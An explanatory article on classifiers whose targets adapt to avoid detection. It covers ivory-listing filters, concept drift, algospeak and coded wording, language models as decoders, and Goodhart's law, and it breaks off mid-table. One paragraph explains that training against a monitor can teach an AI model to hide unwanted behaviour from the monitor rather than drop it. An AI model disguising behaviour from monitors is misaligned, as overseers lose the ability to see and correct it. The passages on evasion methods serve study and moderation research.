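# Classifiers for targets that change to avoid detection

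## What does it mean for a target to change because it is being detected?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as spam and ordinary email, malware and harmless apps, or abusive and acceptable posts. Engineers usually collect past cases whose category is known and use a learning algorithm to search for a rule that reproduces those categories, rather than writing the rule by hand. They then apply the rule to new cases, assuming these will resemble the old ones.

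New cases often stop resembling the ones a classifier was trained on because the world changes. Sometimes, though, they change because somebody behind them knows or guesses that a classifier is in use and gains by getting past it. For example, a spammer rewords the message that a filter caught yesterday. Economists, security researchers and computer scientists all study this problem, under different names. *Strategic classification* usually refers to people who adjust to a decision about themselves, such as loan applicants, and *adversarial machine learning* to attacks on learning systems.

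### A filter for ivory listings

Automatic detection of elephant ivory, which many online marketplaces ban, is a good small example. Hernandez-Castro and Roberts (2015), in *Automatic detection of potentially illegal online sales of elephant ivory*, built a classifier for eBay's UK site. Every Friday for eight weeks in spring 2014, they searched the Antiques category for "ivory" and downloaded the results, 1,159 listings in all. Two former law enforcement officers then reviewed the text and photographs of each listing and marked it as potentially illegal or not.

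The officers' verdict on a listing is its *label*. The listings and labels together are the *training data*. The *target concept* is the category that the classifier is meant to recognise, in this case potentially illegal elephant ivory. A *feature* is a measured property of a case that the classifier uses to classify it. Hernandez-Castro and Roberts deliberately left out the text and photographs and used 37 other features, such as the price, the postage cost, the number of bids and the seller's feedback record. The learning algorithm produced readable if-then rules from these features. One rule flagged a listing if an earlier stage had classified it as elephant ivory, the number of reviews was neither very low nor very high, and postage cost more than £4. It flagged 57 listings, all correctly.

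The classifier agreed with the officers on 93% of listings. It flagged 44 that the officers thought legal (*false positives*) and passed 38 of the 214 that they thought potentially illegal (*false negatives*), which is more than one in six. The 93% slightly overstates how well the classifier did. Most of the listings were legal, so even a filter that passed everything would have agreed with the officers 82% of the time.

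These figures also miss any seller who avoided the word "ivory", because the sample came from a search for that word. *Code word usage in the online ivory trade* shows that such sellers exist. It reports ivory on sale on all four European eBay sites it covered, despite eBay's ban, with much the same code words in each country.

Outside a study, no one has two officers read every listing, so no one counts the false negatives. The Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online's *63.3 million blocked* adds up the prohibited listings and suspected sellers that its member companies blocked between March 2018 and December 2025. That total could rise because filters improved or because the trade grew, and it does not measure the listings that got through.

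### Two forms of drift

*Concept drift* is the general name for a change over time in the data, or in the link between features and the right label. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, write X for the features and y for the label, and say that drift has occurred between times t₀ and t₁ if, for some X,

p_t₀(X, y) ≠ p_t₁(X, y),

where p(X, y) is the probability of meeting that combination of features and label. The change can take two forms. In *virtual drift*, p(X) changes: some features become more or less common. In *real drift*, p(y|X) changes: the same features now imply something different about the label.

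Their example is a person who follows property news while looking for a flat. If the news site appoints a new editor, the style of the articles changes, but articles about dwelling houses remain relevant. If the reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday, articles about holiday homes become relevant instead, though the articles are the same as before. Only the reader's change of interest makes the classifier's old rule for relevance wrong. A new style can still cause problems in practice, because the classifier may have had few articles in that style to learn from.

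Disguise tends to change how common a phrase is and, at the same time, how often it indicates the target. Suppose that 200 listings use a phrase for some permitted material, and 2 of them are for ivory. A filter that passes every listing with that phrase misclassifies 1% of them. If the sellers of 48 more ivory items adopt the phrase, it appears in 248 listings, 50 of them for ivory, and the filter misclassifies about 20%.

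Bayes' rule shows where such a change comes from:

p(y|X) = p(y) · p(X|y) / p(X).

The term p(X|y) describes how the cases in each category look, which is what the sellers changed. The term p(y) describes how common each category is. If the price of ivory doubles and more people list it, a listing with any given combination of price and postage is more likely to be ivory, even if each listing looks the same as it would have before. The definition of a banned item does not change in either situation.

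The *boundary of the category* can also move. The officers counted hippopotamus ivory as a different material. If a law extended the ban to it, some of their labels would become wrong even if no seller changed a listing. New examples help when the outward form changes, and adjusting the threshold may be enough when the mix changes, but when the boundary moves, someone has to relabel the old data.

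Security researchers seldom distinguish these kinds of change. In *ADAPT*, a method for keeping malware detectors up to date, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) separate changes in the features, in the share of each label, and in the relationship between features and labels, p(y|X). They then call all three concept drift because a finite sample is rarely enough to tell them apart, which is reasonable in practice. They also describe a change in p(y|X) as "effectively altering the class definitions", which seems too strong, because the ivory sellers changed p(y|X) without altering any definition.

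### When the drift answers the classifier

Gama and colleagues note that work on concept drift generally assumes that change is unexpected and unpredictable. *Adversarial drift*, which comes from someone or something adapting to the classifier, is less random. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) identify three characteristics of it: only the malicious cases change, the change depends on the classifier in use, and its aim is to make that classifier fail. Because the drift depends on the classifier, whoever chooses the classifier's features has some influence over how the target changes. For example, a filter that relies on either wording or postage costs encourages changes to whichever it uses.

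Harmless cases change too, so the claim that only malicious ones do is better read as a tendency. Alam and colleagues point out that harmless apps change because the Android system underneath them changes, and an honest seller whose listings keep getting flagged has good reason to reword them. The tendency seems real for malware. On two collections of Android apps, Alam and colleagues found that classifiers gave lower average probabilities for malware than for harmless apps, and they infer that malware drifts more. This evidence is somewhat indirect, since malware might also have been harder to recognise from the start.

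Adversarial drift is easy to confuse with evasion and poisoning attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US standards institute NIST, defines these attacks by when they happen. An *evasion* attack alters an input to a finished classifier so that the classifier gets it wrong. A *poisoning* attack inserts or modifies examples during training. One disguised listing is evasion, and it becomes drift only when enough sellers do the same that the data as a whole look different. Gama and colleagues similarly do not count a one-off anomaly as drift. Researchers have mostly studied altered inputs and drift separately, and *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), which tests malware detectors on more than a decade of Android apps, describes their interaction as poorly characterised.

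Papers disagree on what "adversarial concept drift" means. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) uses the term for poisoning, in which an attacker feeds misleading examples to a system that learns continuously, to make it raise a false alarm or adapt in the wrong direction. Sethi and Kantardzic use it only for changes in the cases that a deployed classifier receives, which is the more helpful usage for filters and monitors. The two problems can occur together. If a marketplace retrains its filter on the filter's own past decisions, every ivory listing that the filter missed goes into the training data as an example of legal goods.

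### Disguise, improvement and leaving

So far the sellers have responded to the filter only by hiding. They could also stop selling ivory or sell it somewhere else, and these responses have quite different effects on the classifier and on the world.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes disguise, which it calls gaming, from improvement. Disguise changes only the classifier's prediction, while improvement also changes the true label. In the paper's example, a software company screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, and applicants who find out contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, this is improvement. If good engineers just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions make nobody more skilled, and the feature loses its predictive value. Applicants behave the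 same way in both cases, so observing their behaviour can't show which one it is. That depends on whether the feature is a cause of the label or a symptom of it.

For a classifier f they measure improvement as the average true label after people respond, minus the average before:

I(f) = E[Y after the response to f] − E[Y].

A classifier that relies only on symptoms can still lead people to improve rather than disguise themselves. Miller and colleagues give an example in which changing the cause and the symptom together takes less effort than changing the symptom alone. A coding test result is only a symptom of skill, but if learning to program is the easiest way to pass the test, applicants will learn to program. The *manipulation cost*, meaning the effort needed to change a feature without changing what the classifier is meant to detect, therefore matters as much as the causal structure.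 Miller and colleagues also prove that designing a classifier that leads people to improve is as hard as discovering which features cause the label, which makes it difficult to do from past data alone.

In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), whether people improve or manipulate also depends on how much effort each option takes and how effective it is. When improvement takes little effort, people some way below the pass mark improve, while those close to it manipulate because manipulation is likely enough to work for them. When improvement takes a lot of effort, everyone who responds manipulates. Moving the pass mark shifts the points at which people switch between improving and manipulating, but it does not change the overall pattern.

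"Gaming" sounds like misconduct, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the word usually reflects the operator's point of view. Their definition includes even an honest seller who rewords a wrongly flagged listing and so corrects the marketplace's decision, because the rewording changes the prediction but not the label.

When some targets leave, the mix of cases the classifier sees changes. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) models a firm that screens job candidates with a classifier, then gives those who pass an accurate but costly test. Being hired is worth 1 to a candidate, and the test costs the candidate c. For each group of candidates, the firm publishes the classifier's precision, which is the share of those passing the screen who turn out to be qualified. Candidates do best to apply exactly when their group's precision is at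 least c. If c is 0.4 and a group's published precision is 0.35, the whole group stays away, including its qualified members. Under mild conditions, the firm's choice of classifier can fully determine which groups apply. The classifier's accuracy on those who still apply may then be higher or lower than the accuracy the firm measured on the original population. The paper's experiments simulate candidates' behaviour, so they show how leaving would affect a classifier, not how often people leave.

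Ivory sellers can move to a site that is less strict about removing listings. In Mongabay's *Facebook is a hub for illegal wildlife trade* (2026), one interviewee describes other e-commerce platforms as more willing than Facebook to take down prohibited listings. This doesn't establish whether sellers have moved for that reason, and a marketplace would struggle to find out from its own records. If its filter flags half as many listings this year as last, sellers may have given up ivory, started using words the filter misses, or gone to another site, and the marketplace couldn't tell which from the count alone.

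A disguise can also be so good that retraining no longer helps. Sethi and Kantardzic discuss attackers who imitate legitimate cases so closely that the existing features cannot separate the two classes. New data on those features will not restore the filter, so its owner has to measure something else. Ivory filters have moved in that direction. According to the coalition's *How AI is helping keep endangered species offline and in the wild* (2025), AI models now search listing photographs for Schreger lines, a pattern in the material itself that is characteristic of elephant ivory.

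### Who or what adapts

Sellers, job applicants and people posting on social media adapt by guessing at the filter's rule, trying things and copying what seems to work for others. Some are wrong about what the filter does. Malware authors are more deliberate. Alam and colleagues list obfuscated code, repackaged files and new attack strategies among malware authors' regular responses to detection.

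An AI model under training is an unusual case because the trial and error that a seller goes through over months happens inside the training process. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model in whatever direction raises a score. If developers lower the score each time a *monitor*, a classifier that watches the model's outputs, written reasoning or internal activity, flags unwanted behaviour, the score will rise whether an adjustment ends the behaviour or only keeps the monitor from flagging it. Training can therefore reinforce either, and the model can come to disguise the behaviour without intending to or knowing that a monitor exists. Improvement and disguise both have clear counterparts here, but leaving does not, since the developers choose what the model trains on.

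### Which regularities hold after the response?

Every classifier relies on regularities in past data, some of which may stop holding once people, or a training process, respond to the classifier. A *policy-invariant regularity* continues to hold after decisions depend on it, while a *strategically responsive regularity* weakens or reverses because those affected adapt. Goodhart's law describes this hazard for measures that become targets.

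The ivory filter probably contains both, and they are hard to sort. Hernandez-Castro and Roberts were surprised by how heavily their rules relied on the number of bids. They attribute this to buyers who study the photographs, recognise real ivory and bid for it, so that the number of bids reflects the buyers' judgement. A seller cannot easily put off those buyers without losing the sale. Hernandez-Castro and Roberts predicted that features of this kind would be hard to disguise, because the platform generates many of them automatically. They did not test the prediction on sellers who knew about the filter, and it seems weaker for some features than for others, because sellers set their own prices and postage, and a fixed-price listing attracts no bids.

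If Schreger lines are visible in a photograph, the object is very likely elephant ivory, however the seller words the listing. The absence of visible lines is much weaker evidence that the object is not elephant ivory, because the seller took the photograph and may have avoided showing them.

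## How does language change when people believe a filter is reading?

Sellers who list ivory without using the word are a small share of the people who change their language because they think a filter will read it. On social media this is called *algospeak*, which means changing words so that people understand them but automated moderation doesn't flag them. A familiar English example is "unalive", which replaces words about death and suicide. Some people use algospeak to hide abuse or crime, but many have broken no rule and worry that the filter will flag them by mistake.

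### Banned tags on Instagram

In 2012 Instagram stopped showing search results for some of the tags most popular in communities that treat eating disorders as an acceptable way to live. Users could still post those tags. Other tags stayed searchable, with a warning and links to help. In *Thyghgapp* (2016), Stevie Chancellor and colleagues studied how people reacted, using 2.5 million posts from these communities between 2011 and 2014.

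According to Georgia Tech's own summary, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), people largely stopped using the banned tags and switched to near-copies. The 17 moderated tags turned into hundreds of variants, with an average of about 40 per tag and 107 for one of them. The variants drew 15 to 30% more likes and comments than the originals. Posts with them also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders.

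Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, attributed the extra engagement to search, because someone looking for a tag now found dozens of similar ones and so had more to look at. The most committed members may also have been the ones who bothered to learn the new tags, in which case the ban may mostly have singled out people who were already engaged. The switch in vocabulary is much clearer than its effect on anyone's behaviour. Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable instead and putting links to help organisations on the results page, which would have given people less reason to alter the tags.

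### Guesswork on TikTok

Instagram's users could find out which tags it had banned by searching for them, but TikTok's creators have less information. In the summer of 2022, three researchers interviewed 19 creators in the United States, Britain and Canada, found by searching TikTok for 70 known examples of algospeak. The creators had formed their beliefs about what TikTok restricted by posting things and seeing what stayed up, studying the guidelines, and watching other creators.

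They altered whatever they guessed the filter could read. Most thought it looked for keywords in on-screen text, captions and hashtags, so they altered the text and often said the ordinary word aloud. Some suspected that TikTok also scanned the audio, so they whispered the word or spoke the substitute. A few had switched to gestures. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026), a later study of TikTok, likewise describes users altering their writing, speech and images according to what they believe about moderation.

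Many of the creators also thought that TikTok was adapting to their substitutes. They said that substitutes stopped working once they became popular, and that a new word lasted longer than an old one with a few characters swapped. The researchers' own searches lend this some support, since three of the 70 examples returned no videos, only a reminder of the rules or a crisis line. Otherwise, the interviews are evidence only of what the creators believed, because neither the creators nor the researchers could see why TikTok had removed a particular video or why few people had watched it.

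### Altered captions in Chinese film recaps

To measure how often writers alter words to avoid a filter, researchers need to know which words the writers would otherwise have used. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, found a good source in Chinese film recaps, videos in which a narrator retells a film's plot. The creators embed captions in the picture and often alter a word in the caption while the narrator says it normally.

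Zhao collected 200,913 of these videos from 96 YouTube channels. At least 73 of the channels also posted on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, usually to a much bigger audience. Software extracted the captions, a version of GPT-4o proposed altered terms and their likely meanings, and Zhao checked the proposals by hand. The resulting dictionary of 2,067 altered terms covers only one kind of alteration, in which Latin letters that hint at the pronunciation replace Chinese characters. It omits emoji, euphemisms and missing words, so the totals are a lower bound.

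About 80% of the channels altered words, but only about 15% of the videos contained an altered term. For some of the topics in the dictionary, the table gives the share of uses that creators altered.

| Topic | All videos | Videos with an embedded ad | Ad-free videos from the same channels and days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 5.5% | 3.6% | 6.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4.2% | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| Weapons | 3.5% | 2.4% | 5.8% |
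| Death | 3.2% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Police | 3.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Blood | 2.4% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Superlatives ("most", "first") | 1.8% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Medical terms | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Many creators used algospeak, but it made up a small share of what they wrote. Even for killing, the topic whose wording creators altered most, captions used the ordinary word about 94% of the time.

The superlatives look out of place beside murder and drugs. Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best", and online platforms have punished merchants for making them. Recap creators seem to have picked up the habit of altering such words, even when describing film plots, where rules against misleading customers have little relevance. But the dictionary contains hardly any variants of political leaders' names or of terms for LGBTQ topics. Zhao suspects that creators avoid these subjects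 altogether, which would be a form of leaving that a count of altered words can't measure.

Videos in which creators interrupt the film to promote a product had a lower alteration rate than other videos, by about 1.3 percentage points after allowing for caption length and the channel's popularity. Among the 189 most often altered terms, the gap was about 3.1 points. This surprised Zhao, who expected these creators to be more careful because they had more to lose. In videos with ads, creators altered superlatives and words about blood more, and words about drugs, weapons and police much less, than in their other videos from the same days.

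Zhao interprets this as creators with a sponsor concentrating on the topics the platform has explicitly warned about and relaxing about the others. This fits the superlatives well but the medical terms less well, because Douyin warns about those too and creators altered them at almost the same rate with or without an ad. Sponsors may instead have wanted captions that people could read. Only 498 videos from 26 channels had ads, and a channel's first ad had no detectable effect on its later captions, so the finding is best treated as an unexplained pattern.

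### Why belief matters more than the actual rule

Zhao also compared the creators' choices with the output of two commercial tools, Cizhua and Check51, which creators use to check for risky words before posting. Zhao restored the ordinary words in a 5% sample of the captions and ran the text through both tools. Creators had altered 171 words in the sample, and at least one tool flagged 61 of them (36%). Most of the tools' flags, about 4,000, were on words that creators had left alone. The two tools often gave different reasons why a word was risky.

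Douyin says that many of the alterations are pointless. Li Liang, a vice president, has said that the company's word restrictions apply to e-commerce and not to ordinary users, and dismissed the circulating lists of supposedly sensitive words as rumours. Creators kept making the alterations anyway. They also uploaded the same captions to YouTube, so Douyin's supposed rules affected what people read there too.

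This is less irrational than it looks. Suppose a creator thinks that the ordinary word has a probability p of getting a video suppressed, that suppression would cost L, and that altering the word costs c because some viewers find it annoying. Altering the word pays whenever

p × L > c.

If being punished by the filter would lose a creator 1,000 yuan and altering a word costs 5 yuan, altering it is worthwhile whenever the chance of punishment for the ordinary word exceeds 0.5%. The real filter affects this decision only through the creator's estimate of that chance. The estimate is hard to correct because a creator who always alters a word never sees what would have happened with the ordinary spelling. Views also rise and fall for many other reasons, so any fall can look like a punishment.

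People can change their language in response to a rule that does not exist, and removing a real rule will not necessarily bring the old wording back. Zhao recommends more transparency, although publishing a rule also helps people who have something to hide. The evidence that creators' beliefs about the filter differ from what it does is incomplete. Zhao could not inspect Douyin's filter, the commercial tools may not reflect how it works, and Douyin has an interest in denying that it suppresses ordinary speech. Zhao does show that creators alter words without agreeing on which ones are dangerous, and that they continued after an official denial.

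### The need to stay understood

If altering words were free, people could go on doing it until no filter recognised anything. But they want readers, and readers have to work out what the altered words mean. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, try to measure this limit. They propose that as a writer alters more of a message, both the chance that a detector flags it and the share of people who understand it fall, each along an S-shaped curve. If d is the amount of alteration, U(d) the share of readers who understand and D(d) the probability of detection, an evader wants the d that maximises

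U(d) × (1 − D(d)).

The first factor is a reason to leave the message alone, and the second is a reason to change it. The room for evasion depends on which curve falls first.

To estimate the curves, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19, each 10 to 15 words long. They had GPT-4o pick out the words that most influenced its judgement that a statement was false, and a researcher then altered those words, starting with the most influential. They used five levels of alteration and seven kinds: respellings that produce a non-word, respellings that produce a different word, abbreviations, emoji, paraphrases, code words and sound-alikes. This produced 700 items. Seven language models then judged whether each item contained misinformation and, separately, tried to reconstruct the original words. The reconstruction task measured comprehension.

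It took about 2.7 code words to make GPT-4o-mini miss half of the false statements. The comprehension threshold was only about 0.85, so a single code word was enough to prevent reconstruction in most cases. An appendix gives the detection threshold as 3.7, which would widen the gap. In all seven models, code words made comprehension fail before detection.

On these figures, code words would rarely get a message past the detector and still let a reader understand it. Putting GPT-4o-mini's two fitted curves into the formula above gives a maximum chance of between 3 and 4% that both would happen, however many code words the writer used.

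When a respelling produced another real word, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast began to miss most of the false statements after three or four changes, which leaves some room for evasion. They could still reconstruct the words at every level tested. Sound-alikes and simple character swaps mostly failed to hide anything, probably because the models had seen so many of them.

However, the two thresholds are not quite comparable. A detector can use whatever the writer left unaltered, so it may still recognise a false claim about masks with one word missing, whereas the comprehension test required the missing word itself. A human reader could miss that word and still get the point, so the test probably makes understanding look more fragile than it is. More importantly, no people took part, and Fillies and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with human readers are still needed. The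 models are also old. GPT-4o-mini came out in 2024, and the newest of the seven date from late 2025.

Comprehension also depends on whether readers already know the code. The curves describe a reader who meets each code word for the first time. Members of a group that shares a code would still fully understand the statements after the four substitutions that hid 80% of them from GPT-4o-mini. Fillies and colleagues allow for this by letting the comprehension threshold rise with shared knowledge. A small group can therefore use more code words than someone who wants a mass audience. To reach outsiders, the group has to explain its code or use it where the meaning is obvious, which also lets moderators learn it.

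### Who understands coded wording?

Models are a poor substitute for human readers. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (Okatsu, Takada and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 100 messages from Discord servers connected with cybercrime, chosen because they looked hard to interpret. Three graduate students wrote down what each message meant, first from the message alone, then with the 20 messages before and after it, and finally with the full channel history, web searches and help from a language model. Three other students compared the answers with an agreed interpretation that an information security expert had reviewed.

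| Reader | Message alone | With 40 surrounding messages | With full history and outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (average) | 2.7 | 5.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33 | 41 | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37 | 58 | not tested |

The numbers are correct interpretations out of 100. The students' last score is somewhat inflated because the same three students had worked out the agreed interpretation together. Their first two scores are still very low. With forty messages of context, they could often tell that a conversation was about something illegal but not what a particular term meant.

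Language models were generally better at interpreting the Discord messages than people outside the community, although algospeak is usually described as wording that people understand and machines don't. Models are trained on a great deal of slang, which gives them an advantage over most outsiders. This may also explain why the models in the COVID-19 experiment did so badly with code words. A researcher had made up those substitutions, whereas the Discord slang was already in use and could have appeared in the training data. The models in the Discord study mostly went wrong when a coded phrase also had a sensible literal meaning, or when an abbreviation referred to something only locals would know.

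Human readers also differ in which evasive wording they notice. In *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, Agarwal and Falade (2026) studied 13,780 posts with highly evasive wording from Reddit climate discussions. They conclude that readers in general can recognise a euphemism, but that noticing misused scientific jargon takes expertise. However, they used a language model to rate harm, and its ratings agreed only fairly well with those of experts, so the result needs confirming with a range of real readers.

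### Language models as decoders

Models can often work out what coded wording means, so a platform can use them to look for it. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tested three more recent models on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, most of them from spring 2026. Two trained annotators had marked 45% of the posts as containing coded expressions. With a few examples and no further guidance, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 classified 79 to 82% of the posts correctly. Conventional classifiers trained on labelled posts were at most 68% accurate when tested on keywords that were not in their training data.

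Firoozfar and colleagues then added descriptions of 11 ways of hiding meaning, such as altering the spelling, substituting sounds, using symbols or switching languages. The descriptions focus on how a reader gets from the altered form back to the meaning, and don't list current code words. Accuracy rose to between 83 and 84%, and some methods became much easier to detect. GPT-5.4, for example, went from finding 59% of the posts that used rule-based codes to finding 95%.

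These methods are a promising feature for a classifier. A particular code word is easy to drop, as the Instagram tags were, but any replacement still has to let readers work out the meaning, and there may be a limited number of ways to do that. About 15% of the coded expressions in the posts combined two or more of the methods, which suggests that some new codes are recombinations of old ones. The idea that the methods outlast the words is still a hypothesis, because the posts cover only a few months. Firoozfar and colleagues say the approach needs testing on samples from different periods, and they expect some entirely new methods to appear.

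Performance depends heavily on the language. With the same descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 81% accuracy on 800 Chinese reviews, GPT-5.4 reached 70% and DeepSeek V4 reached 63%. *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025) found that leading models of the time often missed real Chinese insults disguised with similar-sounding characters. Asking the models to reason step by step could make them worse, while prompts that drew on the pronunciation helped. In the English COVID-19 statements, sound-alikes were among the easiest alterations for models, so a filter's weak points in one language are a poor guide to its weak points in another.

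Coded wording is also much rarer in ordinary text than in most test sets. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, studied Chinese Google Maps reviews in which customers hide a complaint inside text that looks positive or neutral. They read 5,391 restaurant reviews and found 19 coded ones, or 0.35%. They then searched for more coded reviews and built a collection of 7,744 reviews, 900 of them coded. The best model on this collection, DeepSeek-V3.2, found 79% of the coded reviews, and 77% of the reviews it flagged were coded.

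Those figures would be very different at the natural rate. If the test covered the whole collection, the model wrongly flagged about 3% of the ordinary reviews. Among 100,000 reviews with 0.35% coded, it would correctly flag about 280 and wrongly flag about 3,100, so only about one flag in twelve would be right. The real rate of false alarms might be lower, because the collection includes many ordinary reviews that the researchers chose because they looked suspicious. Even so, a platform could not reasonably act on these flags without checking them.

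### Harmless speech in coded form

A flag can be correct even when the person flagged has done nothing wrong. The diners in Wan and colleagues' reviews were complaining about food, and some may have disguised their complaints because they feared retaliation. Several of the 19 TikTok creators made sex education videos, and others spoke about sexual assault. One said that TikTok had removed an educational video as harassment because the word "harassment" appeared on screen, and that similar videos stayed up when the word was partly disguised. A sex educator said that TikTok had removed an anatomical diagram but left explicit videos up. We don't have TikTok's side of these cases, but if a filter ignores context, someone describing an assault has the same reason to disguise a word as someone threatening one.

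If the platform learns that a substitute means "sex" and treats it like the original word, the educator faces the same filtering as before, with a less readable video. If the platform treats disguise as a sign of bad intent, the educator is worse off than if they had used the original word, because trying to avoid a wrong decision now counts against them. Fillies and colleagues found that models often flagged statements containing emoji that the models could not translate back into words. A filter can evidently flag a message without recovering its meaning, which is a particular danger for people whose coded messages are harmless.

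Unusual language may not be coded. The annotators who worked on the Chinese reviews disagreed mainly about regional dialect, which can look like deliberate disguise to someone who doesn't speak it. One expression they first took for code turned out to be ordinary Beijing dialect.

Firoozfar and colleagues warn that how a writer hides a meaning does not show why, and that vulnerable people use the same methods as abusers. They suggest using a decoder only to recover what a post says, and leaving a separate model or a human reviewer to judge intent, target and harm. They have not yet tested this arrangement. The sex educator's decoded post could then be recognised as a lesson, provided that the second stage handles context better than the keyword filter that prompted the disguise.

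## Why do patterns in past data break once decisions depend on them?

When a platform learns what a code word means and starts filtering it, people have a reason to stop using the word, and it is no longer a good sign of what they are talking about. Economists ran into the same problem decades earlier, when steady relations in past government statistics changed after governments based policies on them. Their explanation applies to classifiers too, because it separates the part of a relation that changes when people react from the part that stays the same. In simple cases, it also gives the size of the change.

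### Relations that survive a change elsewhere

*Autonomy of Economic Relations* (Hendry and Morgan, 1995) contains a 1938 memorandum by the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch about Jan Tinbergen's statistical work on business cycles. Frisch thought the work was perhaps the most important advance in the field for years. But he doubted that a relation fitted to data is the same kind of thing as a relation in economic theory, which Tinbergen had more or less taken for granted.

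Haavelmo (1944), in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, developed Frisch's point with the example of a car. Someone who drives on a flat, dry road and records the pressure on the pedal and the top speed will find a very accurate relation between them. The driver can use this relation to reach a chosen speed, but it could fail as soon as any working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold. Haavelmo, borrowing Frisch's term, called such laws highly *autonomous*. A relation is more autonomous if it would hold in a wider range of circumstances.

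A relation that has lasted a long time is not necessarily autonomous, because it may have lasted only because nothing happened that would have broken it. The number of bids helped to identify ivory listings on eBay during the eight weeks of that study, but the filter had not yet given any seller a reason to change it. Eight years of such data would be no better evidence of how well the feature would work once sellers knew about it.

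Suppose a designer is choosing from a set of possible rules. People respond to whichever rule is in use, so each rule produces its own data. A regularity is policy-invariant over that set if it holds in the data under every rule, and strategically responsive if people's adaptation weakens or reverses it under some of them. A claim of invariance therefore needs to specify the set of rules, since a regularity might hold when the penalty for a flag is a warning and fail when the penalty is a ban.

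### Inflation and unemployment

In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical patterns tend to collapse when someone tries to use them to control events. This is the original *Goodhart's law*. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Neither version explains why the patterns collapse or how large the collapse will be.

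Robert Lucas gave an explanation a year after Goodhart's article. At the time, large forecasting models included a *Phillips curve*, a relation in past data between high inflation and low unemployment. Many economists took it to mean that governments could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) argued that the models could not support this conclusion, however well they fitted past data.

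Lucas's example has sellers spread over many separate markets. Each seller sees the price in their own market but not the general price level. When their price rises unexpectedly, it may be because demand for their product has grown, in which case it pays to produce more. Or all prices may be rising, in which case it doesn't. Sellers can't tell which, so they assume it is partly one and partly the other, and produce somewhat more. Surprise inflation therefore raises output, which usually goes with lower unemployment:

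output above normal = s × θ × (inflation − expected inflation).

Here s is how strongly sellers respond to a perceived rise in the relative price of their own product, and θ is the share of a surprise price rise that they attribute to their own market.

Suppose s × θ is 0.5 and sellers expect inflation of 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal, and in a year with no inflation it is 1% below. An economist who plots these years will find a stable line. If the government then holds inflation at 4%, the line predicts that output will stay 1% above normal permanently. But once sellers expect 4%, the term in brackets is zero and output returns to normal, while inflation remains at 4%.

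The slope of the line can change as well. Lucas derives θ from how much prices vary:

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²),

where τ² is the variance of relative prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expect. If the two are equal, θ is one half. If erratic policy makes σ² four times as large, θ drops to one fifth, because sellers learn that most surprises are just inflation. The same surprise then raises output by only two fifths as much as before.

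The fitted line between inflation and output is strategically responsive, although the sellers only want to know what their product is worth and aren't trying to defeat the government. The equation that includes their expectations is more likely to stay the same when policy changes, since Lucas saw no reason for s or τ² to vary systematically with demand policy.

The general argument is now called the *Lucas critique*. The equations in an economic model describe what people choose to do, and their best choices depend on the conditions they face, including policy. A change in policy will therefore change the equations that an economist was using to predict its effects.

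Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them. If an equation had recently predicted too high, they lowered its intercept (the constant term) by the average error. Such corrections keep up with slow drift, but they don't predict what a new policy would do. Similarly, a filter that its owner retrains every week may have an excellent record, but the owner couldn't use that record to predict what would happen if a flag began to result in a ban.

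Lucas also thought that people's responses are predictable only when they and the forecaster share roughly the same view of the policy. If a government changes course repeatedly without explaining the pattern, people find out slowly, and nobody can estimate in advance how they will respond. Similarly, TikTok's creators respond to what they guess about the filter, so even an engineer with full access to it could not predict their responses from the filter alone.

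### How far manipulation moves a prediction

Nearly fifty years after his original article, Goodhart helped to work out the size of the effect for a simple kind of machine learning. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) considers a statistician who fits a linear prediction rule to past data that nobody had manipulated, then publishes the rule. Future applicants can then alter their features, at a known cost, to get a higher prediction.

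A lender's credit score is a convenient example. Suppose a feature has weight β in the score, and shifting it by an amount a costs an applicant (c/2)a². A larger c means that the feature is harder to manipulate. The shift adds βa to the score, so the applicant chooses a to maximise

βa − (c/2)a².

Shifting the feature slightly further gains the applicant β per unit and costs c × a per unit. The applicant stops where the two are equal, at a = β/c, which raises the score by β × β/c = β²/c. If the weight is negative, the applicant shifts the feature downwards and the score rises by the same amount.

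Say the lender uses two features, unused credit and length of credit history. Applicants can easily raise their unused credit by moving a debt elsewhere for a few weeks, but they can do little about the length of their credit history.

| Feature | Weight β | Cost c | Shift β/c | Added to score β²/c | Cost to applicant β²/2c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused credit | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
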